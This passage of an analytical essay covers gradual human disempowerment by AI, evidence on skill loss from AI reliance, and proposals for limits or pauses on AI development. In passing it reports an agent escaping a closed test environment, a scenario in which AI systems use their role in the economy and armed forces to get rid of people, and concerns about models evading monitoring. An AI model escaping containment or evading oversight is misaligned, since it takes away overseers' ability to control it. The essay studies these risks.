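In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that a loss of control is approaching. They distinguish inventing AI methods from making products and from adopting those products, and argue that adoption takes decades because organisations have to change first. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station because they had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers before they could benefit. In high-stakes work, safety concerns slow adoption further. One widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing because its data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases.

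If they are right, people will have time to notice problems and pass laws. Butler's contented party expected slowness to have the opposite effect, because change would be too gradual to shock anyone into resisting. Both effects are possible. When adoption is slow, dependence should become hard to reverse more slowly, which gives people longer to back out, but they still have to notice the harm, and people are bad at noticing slow harms. *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, leaves open whether mental reliance on AI is an early sign of gradual disempowerment or a passing adjustment like earlier ones.

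A critic on the LessWrong forum raised a different objection in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that the effects of AI could arrive slowly and still be unlike those of earlier technologies. This is right, and it matters for the comparison with electricity. Factories that adopted electric motors still needed workers and managers. If a technology replaced both, slow adoption would give people longer to prepare, but they would be preparing for a different situation from the one electricity created.

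Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to be tempted to let AI handle whole jobs. They think the resulting errors will act as a "natural check against ceding too much control", since poorly controlled AI won't make business sense. Burck said nearly the same in 1964, and the answer to both is that the check weakens as the systems improve. Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that having a person approve every decision usually ends in rubber-stamping or in losing to a less careful competitor, as happened to the bank clerk in the example about Wiener. They prefer audits, automatic cut-outs and monitoring that calls a person only when something looks wrong.

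"AI as Normal Technology" draws its best evidence on competition from self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the field, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and dropped out. Regulators could threaten to revoke a licence, and it was obvious who was responsible for a crash. The paper contrasts this with social media, where companies raced to make feeds more compelling and regulators were slow to act, largely because nobody could attribute a particular harm to a particular product. Gradual dependence looks much more like social media. If a town loses its last person who can plan a bus network, there will be no clear evidence of what caused the loss. The paper also leaves out military AI, where falling behind is most dangerous for a country.

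A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to describe a future where chief executives leave most big decisions to AI. That would fit the delegation pathway fairly well. A chief executive who can dismiss the system and decide for himself still has control, but he does little more than approve its recommendations if he can't judge them and his rivals all follow the advice of their own systems.

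Their case for control also assumes that AI won't become much more capable than people working with AI's help. To make this testable, they predicted that AI wouldn't clearly beat trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks and that people are already close to the limit. They also discount persuasion experiments in which participants give up little, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity, since people often give to charity willingly. If AI did clearly beat people at either task, it would be harder to trust that people could keep AI in check, even with AI's help.

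Narayanan and Kapoor answered their critics in a September 2025 companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They repeat that having instant access to a tool is different from building it into an organisation's work. They also say that it is hard to find a middle position between their view and that of people who expect a rapid takeover, because the two sides have such different ideas of how technology causes social change. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, are similarly impatient with forecasts in which AI dissolves human institutions. Their complaint applies less to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect the institutions to survive and keep working without people.

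Commenting directly on Kasirzadeh, Narayanan and Kapoor share her interest in slow, systemic damage, including inequality, concentrated power and the decline of the free press, which they call extremely serious. But they think it is unlikely to be existential, and they blame the ordinary course of capitalism more than cyberattackers. They are therefore closer to the other side than their title suggests. Both sides expect companies to use AI in ways that weaken ordinary people's influence, but disagree about whether people could later win it back.

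### Sudden takeover and helpful machines

Other writers think AI will change the world too quickly for gradual disempowerment to run to completion. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligent system to kill everyone soon after someone builds it. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, the decisive events take only a few years. How much this matters depends on the yearly risk of a sudden takeover. If gradual disempowerment would take thirty years, the chance of getting through that period without a sudden takeover is about 21 per cent at a yearly risk of 5 per cent, and about 74 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent.

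The dangers of gradual dependence and sudden takeover also overlap. In one ending of *AI 2027*, competition with China leads the American government to give AI systems a growing role in the economy and the armed forces, which the systems later use to get rid of people. Because a takeover is easier for machines that already run the factories, someone who expects a sudden end still has a reason to care about dependence, although the loss of skills over thirty years would no longer be the main worry.

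The most hopeful reply is that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its users intend, would help people notice the drift and correct it. A citizen could ask her assistant whether a proposed law would reduce her influence, and a government could ask what its economy would look like in twenty years. Such advice would remove one of the main obstacles to resistance in Butler's argument, that each step looks harmless to busy people. It would also weaken Winner's objection that people organise only after the damage is done.

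Kulveit dislikes this reply and, in the post about shell games, describes it as handing the problem to future AIs. He and his colleagues argue that AI can serve its individual users faithfully while the institutions around them drift. An honest adviser to each mill owner would still recommend buying the new looms. Good warnings also don't guarantee action. Governments have had competent advice about climate change for decades but have struggled to get one another to act on it.

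Faithful AI could also help with that part, for instance by drafting agreements between rivals and checking whether the rivals keep them. It would have to do so while the people it advised could still enforce those agreements.

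## What studies of reliance on AI have measured

People can enforce an agreement, or take a task back from a machine, only if they know how and can bear the consequences. Researchers have recently begun to measure whether using AI weakens these abilities. The slippery-slope argument includes three separate claims: that using AI weakens people's unaided skills, makes it harder for them to stop relying on it, and makes them more likely to delegate further tasks.

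Each claim could be true without the others. A driver might forget her way around town but relearn it in a week, so losing the skill would hardly make it harder for her to give up the machine. An office might be unable to give up a program because all its files are in that program's format, even though nobody there has lost a skill. People might delegate more each year because the software keeps improving, regardless of what they delegated before.

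### Colonoscopy with and without AI

The best-known evidence on skill comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software at the end of 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The clinics then switched it on or off according to the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648).

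The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. It would be alarming if a few months of occasional help from AI made such experienced doctors miss more adenomas. But the study compared two periods that differed in more than the use of AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection in the later period.

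The colonoscopy study didn't adjust for workload. Including examinations with AI, the doctors did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795, and busier doctors may miss more whether or not they use new software. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised caution about blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, that doctors found per examination hardly changed.

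Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen and looked less carefully when the software was off. Doctors can probably break that habit faster than they can relearn a skill, so it matters whether the drop lasts once the software is gone.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence that clinicians perform worse without AI after using it only in the Polish study. A second source is a Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), which followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

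| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the Polish study, suggest that the two studies' results differ because the Norwegians had stopped using AI when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary.

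That is plausible, but the trial is weak evidence for it. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error is also wide enough to allow for a drop from 28 to about 23 per cent among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. A better test of recovery would be to switch off the software at the Polish clinics for some months and see whether detection returned to its old level.

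### Learning with an assistant

Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skills that experts risk losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them knew. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that would write all the code if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

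The programmers who had used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need to check an AI's work. The AI users finished only about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas, or questioned it about the code it had written, scored much higher than those who let it do the work. But these groups had two to seven members each, and keener programmers may have asked more questions.

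Much larger experiments had similar results. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. About half the participants, chosen at random, could consult a chatbot while they practised on fractions or reading questions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more questions.

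| Experiment | People analysed | Correct: AI group / others | Skipped: AI group / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass that test by copying the chatbot's answers, so more of the weakest participants stayed in that group. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone before the chatbot appeared, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipped questions was no longer significant.

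In that second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly used the chatbot to get answers. On the later test, they got 65 per cent right, while those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. The groups had done about equally well at the start. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who just wanted to finish may have asked it for answers and also made less effort on the test.

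Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but a fifteen-minute session of fractions doesn't show that people will lose influence over the state. They tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts until the next day. The results may also reflect missed practice more than lost skill, because the people without a chatbot had just worked through the problems themselves. One missed session hardly matters for someone who already knows fractions, but missed practice would matter more if a whole generation relied on chatbots this way, which is close to Russell's worry about skills that nobody passes on.

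The best longer-term evidence comes from chess. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)* (Glessmer, 2026) describes a twelve-week home course that Stefanos Poulidis and colleagues gave to 216 chess club members. About half the players were 18 or younger. According to the project's *Research platform overview*, the software alerted all the players to critical positions, but only some could also ask it to reveal a move. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the players who could ask for moves improved by 30 per cent and the others by 64 per cent.

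One extra button made a large difference, but both groups had help from AI and both improved. The study therefore shows that one design teaches better than another, but not that AI left anyone worse off than they would have been without it.

Outside experiments, it is hard to tell who has used AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looked for signs of AI-assisted practice among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, between 2018 and 2025. Users who showed stronger signs improved more slowly, except those on the rosters of two major student competitions. The paper suggests that these competitions, which forbid AI, select people who use it to practise more rather than less. It is also possible that people turn to AI because they have stopped improving.

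### Whether delegation leads to more delegation

The chess study also bears on the claim that using AI makes people more likely to delegate further. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the players who could ask for moves knew they were relying on the AI too much, yet used it more as the course went on. In the Anthropic experiment, four programmers began by asking the assistant a question or two, and within 35 minutes they were leaving all the code to it.

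An increase in use doesn't show that earlier use caused the increase. The chess players may have got tired of thinking hard by the tenth week, and the programmers were running out of time. To test for this, researchers could give half the players the extra button for six weeks and then give it to everybody. If the first group then pressed it more often than the newcomers, earlier use would be the likely cause.

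Liu and colleagues propose that when a chatbot finishes a task in seconds, people get used to that speed. Doing the task themselves then feels slower and harder than before, so they become more inclined to ask the chatbot next time. This would be a causal slippery slope driven by convenience. However, the researchers never offered the chatbot again after removing it, so they couldn't see whether people who had used it would now use it more.

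Lower prices could explain some of the growth more simply. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found in an experiment with logic puzzles that people asked for simulated AI help more often when it cost them less. AI has become much cheaper and better, which would raise use even among people with no earlier experience of it. The same changes could also explain a result in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), where the share of people who regarded AI as normal for regular work rose from 19 to 65 per cent over three waves. The study's percentages also suggest that only about twenty people took part in each wave.

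*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of delegation, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, and their example is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation.

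Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly looked for the *potential* for disempowerment. In one pattern, users asked Claude dozens of times what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send its wording unchanged. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but with only four levels, many could still be wrong.

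Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might lead someone into seriously false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe delegation of personal decisions was rarer, but still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. If moderate cases are included, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed some potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In 0.018 per cent of all conversations, there were signs that someone had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The true figure is probably higher, because most people who regret a message have no reason to tell the chatbot.

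The researchers looked for a trend in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though they stayed below 10 per cent. The rise appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards those topics can't explain all of it. But the people giving ratings may have changed. For example, as Claude made fewer plain mistakes, fewer people would have rated it to complain about them, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample.

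Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but much less often when they had acted on Claude's advice and showed regret. This pattern fits the premise that each step is attractive to the person taking it, and it gives companies a reason to worry about training on such ratings. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training, on prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged such replies.

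*Who's in Charge?* can't show that delegation leads to more delegation, because the researchers saw separate conversations and couldn't follow a person from one to the next. They couldn't tell whether a user who asked Claude to write a difficult message in March asked for ten more by June or never did it again.

### What it would cost to stop

Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code its staff contributed in September 2026. Infobae reported the figure that October in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, adding that each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

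These figures show very heavy use, but they don't show that Anthropic couldn't stop. Someone who takes the lift to her third-floor office every day can still use the stairs when it breaks. The share of code written by Claude also doesn't show that people write less than they used to. If Claude wrote 95 per cent of an engineer's code and her total was 45 times the 2024 level, the remaining 5 per cent would be more than double what she contributed in 2024. It seems unlikely that she writes that much, since engineers have moved towards reviewing, and the two figures may count code differently.

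If Anthropic gave up Claude and its engineers returned to their 2024 pace, the company would lose about 98 per cent of its current code output, a huge loss while its competitors kept their own AI. But Anthropic was a working company in 2024, so it would be unable to go back only if something else had changed, such as its engineers forgetting how to write code or its code growing too large for people to maintain by hand. The Anthropic experiment gives some reason to worry that new engineers may never learn to find errors well. The 90 per cent figure doesn't show whether this has happened.

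A warning about Chinese models comes closer to a claim about how hard it is to stop using a system once it has been adopted. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, an article in The Record, describes a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese models that anyone can download and run, because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairmen called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

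This is Collingridge's advice to act while change is still easy. But the chairmen were arguing for a restriction, and "years" is a forecast, not a measurement. The time needed probably varies widely. A firm that sends its customers' questions to a standard model may be able to switch to another in days, while one that has retrained a model on its own records and built other software around it may need much longer. The chairmen were also writing about replacing Chinese models with American ones. A company that did this would depend on AI as much as before, so even an accurate estimate of the time needed to switch would not show how long it would take to stop using AI.

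In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten office workers and other professionals who often used chatbots to stop for four days and keep a diary. Winner had proposed similar trials for cars and telephones. The participants ran into gaps in their usual way of working, and found that using chatbots had become a norm they could hardly escape. Doing the work themselves also reminded some of them what they valued in it. Like the trials Winner proposed, a four-day trial with ten people can show only what kinds of trouble to expect.

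### A study of the whole chain

To test the whole argument, a study would have to follow the same people from their first use of AI to their later decisions about it. Suppose 120 insurance offices that don't use AI agree to take part for two years. Researchers choose 40 at random to receive software that drafts decisions on claims. Another 40 get the same software but work without it one day a week, and the last 40 get no software. Every six months, all the offices work for a week without AI on claims of similar difficulty.

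If the AI offices did worse in those weeks than the offices that had never had the software, they would have lost ability and not just the software's help. The researchers could measure the harm from removing the software by recording delays, mistakes and each office's recovery time, and check whether that harm grew from one test to the next. At the end, they would offer every office the same new system, which settles claims without a person.

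If the offices with AI accepted the new system more often than those without, earlier delegation would have made further delegation more likely. If the AI offices with a weekly day of practice kept their skills and accepted the system less often than the other AI offices, lost skill would probably be part of the reason. If all three groups accepted it equally often, the slippery-slope argument would look much weaker, at least for insurance claims.

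As of December 2026, nobody appears to have done a study like this. The chess experiment comes closest, since it followed both learning and use for twelve weeks, but it had no group without AI and didn't measure exit cost. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure reliance straight after people use AI, and that even the longer studies tend to measure whether people trust AI appropriately, not whether they can still reason without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, while companies' usage records cover vast numbers of people but don't show what they have learned.

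The insurance study would also be hard to run. The software would improve during the two years, and employees in the offices without it could use a chatbot on their own phones. Firms might also refuse to go without AI for that long if their competitors had it. The researchers should record those refusals and the reasons for them, because a firm that can't wait two years for AI would probably find it hard to give up later.

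## Proposals to stop partway in building AI

An insurance firm can choose only among the AI systems that somebody has built. Since 2025, several groups have proposed that the companies building these systems stop, or at least wait, before they build machines that people can't control. Such a proposal needs a stable stopping point. The oldest candidate is the line between software that gives advice and software that acts.

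### Tools and agents

Tool AI answers or advises but doesn't act on its own in pursuit of goals. According to *Tool AI*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, the term comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He used it in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's research group. His example was Google Maps. In a passage quoted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he says the program is far more intelligent than he is at planning routes but has no goal it tries to maximise. It displays a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky agreed that an AI agent could be dangerous, but he thought nobody needed to build one.

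The essayist Gwern Branwen gave the best-known reply in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He argues that owners will want agents rather than tools for two reasons. First, an agent gets more done for less money, because a tool has to wait while a person reads its advice and acts on it. People who insist on tools therefore lose business to people who don't. Second, agents will be more intelligent. Learning involves choices, such as which data to study or which calculation to run next, and a system that has learned to choose actions can get better at these choices too.

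*Tools want to become agents*, a forum post, adds a shorter argument. If someone asks a tool for the best way to reach a goal with her resources, the tool is one of those resources. The best plan may therefore be to let the tool run the project. If so, she can still refuse, but she would be accepting a worse plan than the one she asked for.

Gwern's economic claim has held up well. According to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI reported in September 2026 that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says that AI systems have begun to automate more of the work of building their successors, and proposes that AI companies publish how much of their research and development AI performs. AI companies are unusually keen to use their own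 products, so their experience is weak evidence about AI use by dentists or town councils.

The claim about intelligence is harder to check. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with a turn to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and gets rewards for good results. Gwern would have expected this. But the agents of 2026 were first trained to predict text, which involves no action, and much of their knowledge comes from that training.

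The spread of agents shows that AI development didn't stop at tools when nobody was enforcing that limit. No government had forbidden agents, and no leading company had promised to do without them. People still use tools, too. Millions of drivers follow Google Maps, although Google's sister company Waymo runs driverless taxis. A person can therefore choose to stop at tools, but, as Gwern argued, she can't make her competitors do the same.

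### Where the proposals draw the line

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, revived the idea of tool AI with several colleagues in "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks" (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would propose theories to explain what people have observed, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories and reporting how uncertain it was. Neither would have goals. People could use it for research and as a guardrail on AI agents, blocking any action it judged too likely to do harm.

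The guardrail is a partial answer to Gwern, because it allows for other people building agents. But somebody has to decide how much risk is too much, and a company that chooses a cautious setting will have its agents blocked more often than its rival's. A Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would most probably achieve some aim, then take that action. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) had proposed that people get the benefits of general intelligence from many specialised services instead of from one agent. These services could act, but each would have a bounded job.

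In "Keep the Future Human" (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues that governments should ban systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He would still permit systems with one or two of these qualities, such as a driverless car that can only drive. To enforce the ban, he would cap computation at 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it.

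Computation is easy to count, but a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then after three years a company could stay within the cap while training a model that would once have needed 27 times as much computation. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that rules based on the scale of training also miss what companies gain by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Aguirre's second cap addresses some of this problem.

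In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, defined as AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signers ranged from Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The prohibition would not affect existing products. But the statement defines superintelligence by what it can do, so a company might learn that it had built a prohibited system only by testing the finished model.

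Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a halt now. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung makes the climbers five times richer, except for one that kills everybody. Nobody knows which rung that is, so the ladder resembles Walton's grey zone, but with a much worse outcome.

A small calculation shows why they don't expect the companies to stop by themselves. Suppose each rung multiplies a company's wealth by five, except for one fatal rung, which is equally likely to be any of the next ten. Suppose also that the company counts disaster only as the loss of its own money. The first rung is then an excellent bet, with a 90 per cent chance of success. Even with two rungs left, the chance is 50 per cent, which is still worth taking for a fivefold gain. The company would stop only when one rung was left, since it would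 know that rung was fatal, but there is a 90 per cent chance that it hits the fatal rung before then. If it also counted everyone else's lives, it would not climb the first rung.

The halt they propose is correspondingly strict. It would put even a small cluster of advanced chips under international monitoring and forbid publishing research that makes AI training more efficient.

### OpenAI's movable limit

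In 2023, OpenAI's leaders argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, partly because it was getting cheaper to build. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

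Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes a reason for wanting limits even on AI that does what people intend: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Wiener had made a similar point about clever slaves.

As a yardstick they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores on 22 November. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To score it, researchers give it text that it hasn't seen and record the probability, p, that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For N tokens:

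loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss, a measure of prediction error, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once it had fallen to about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Nobody could have guessed from those two percentages that one model would write passable emails and the other would do new mathematics. It's equally hard to say what a model at 50 per cent could do, and so where a limit should go.

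Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman leave open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that ignored it. They do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

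That is too harsh, because a conditional limit can still stop a company that fails to meet the condition. But someone other than the company has to judge whether the condition has been met, and OpenAI hasn't proposed anyone. It did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. So at least one company has stopped for a while without an agreement, though it says it lost ground to its competitors by pausing.

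In an interview published on 7 December, Pachocki said the industry must establish a stopping point. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) summarises why he thinks companies that want to slow down don't: a company that slows down alone risks handing control of the technology to one that doesn't. These companies are in the same position as Butler's mill owner.

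### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three reasons why loss alone would be a poor limit.

A limit on loss misses most of what reinforcement learning adds, because that happens after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A limit between their two losses would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

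Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z. The first Z in the test makes its perplexity infinite, but the model can still be brilliant without that letter. An auditor would notice this, but subtler tricks might pass. A model that halved its probability for the right token in one place out of ten would forget nothing, but its loss would rise by about 0.07, which is nearly a third of the way back from 0.76 to GPT-3.5's score.

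Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its own reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore track not only loss but also the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

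Most of the later responses agree with him. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to track AI's share of the work of developing models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, accepts perplexity as one measure among several and worries most about cheating. He adds that nobody can compare the companies' scores until they all use the same test text. Each company currently tests on its own private code.

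Larsen and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even with a perfect measure. If companies can't train better models but can still invent better methods, they will accumulate methods they haven't used. Suppose half of normal progress comes from methods that researchers can develop under the limit. A company that broke the limit after a month would gain half a month's progress at once, and one that broke it after a year would gain six months' worth, so the limit gets more tempting to break the longer it holds. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on methods as well, but they favour OpenAI's proposal even without that restriction, because it would gain time and could be improved later.

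### Four conditions for a line that holds

A stopping point is more likely to last if people can measure where it is and check that nobody has crossed it. It also helps if they would gain little by crossing it and can stay behind it without giving up something they already depend on. The table compares the proposals on these four conditions.

| Proposal | Can people measure the line? | Can they check it? | Gain from crossing | Exit cost |
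|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only tools, such as Scientist AI | Poorly | Poorly, since a short program makes a tool an agent | Large and immediate | High where agents are in use |
| Aguirre's caps | Yes, but the caps must keep falling | Fairly well, at large data centres | Large | Moderate |
| Ban on superintelligence | Not before testing | Poorly | Possibly enormous | None yet |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's halt | Yes | Fairly well, with intrusive inspection | Large, and growing if secret research continues | Low if existing models stay in use |
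| OpenAI's evolving limits | Partly | Only with outside auditors | Large, and growing as methods pile up | Low at first |

No proposal does well on all four criteria. Limits on things that nobody has built would disrupt users least, but those things are the hardest to measure. A halt is the exception because it would go by date, much like the Erewhonian cut-off. An inspector can see that a model was trained after the deadline without knowing how intelligent it is.

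Checking is probably the condition people can do most about. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic, which he runs, to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. They could read the training code and look for tricks with the letter Z, but they can't enter a company that refuses them or a laboratory in a hostile country. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow.

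The hardest condition to satisfy is that crossing the limit brings little gain. Governments can reduce the gain by penalising countries that stay out of an agreement, as the CFC treaty showed. The penalties would have to be very large if crossing the limit could bring a lasting lead in every industry and in war.

### Dependence below the line

Even if a limit on AI's capabilities held, it wouldn't stop people from becoming more dependent on the AI it allowed. Suppose every company froze its models tomorrow. If a tenth of a country's offices had already handed most of their paperwork to AI, and a tenth of the remaining offices did so each year, 69 per cent would have done so after ten years. Their experienced clerks would have retired, and giving up the software would cost far more than on the day of the freeze. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption takes decades, most of this growth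 in dependence is still to come.

A freeze might even speed up dependence on machines. A firm that hesitates to rebuild its work around a model that will be out of date in six months would have less reason to wait. Some people would also take a legal limit as a sign that everything below it was safe, which is the kind of inference Volokh describes.

A cap on AI's abilities protects people from one part of gradual disempowerment, because institutions still need them for whatever AI can't do. How well it protects them depends on where the cap is. Altman and Brockman want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, but the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe could arrive well before any company reached that limit, because it doesn't require AI to surpass people.

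According to The Executive Brief's *Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki warn*, Altman and Pachocki have also written that automating everything would be "unfulfilling" and "dangerous". This is closer to a concern about dependence, but it doesn't set a limit. A rule aimed at dependence might require a hospital to keep enough trained staff to run for a week without its AI, however intelligent the AI is.

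### The case against stopping early

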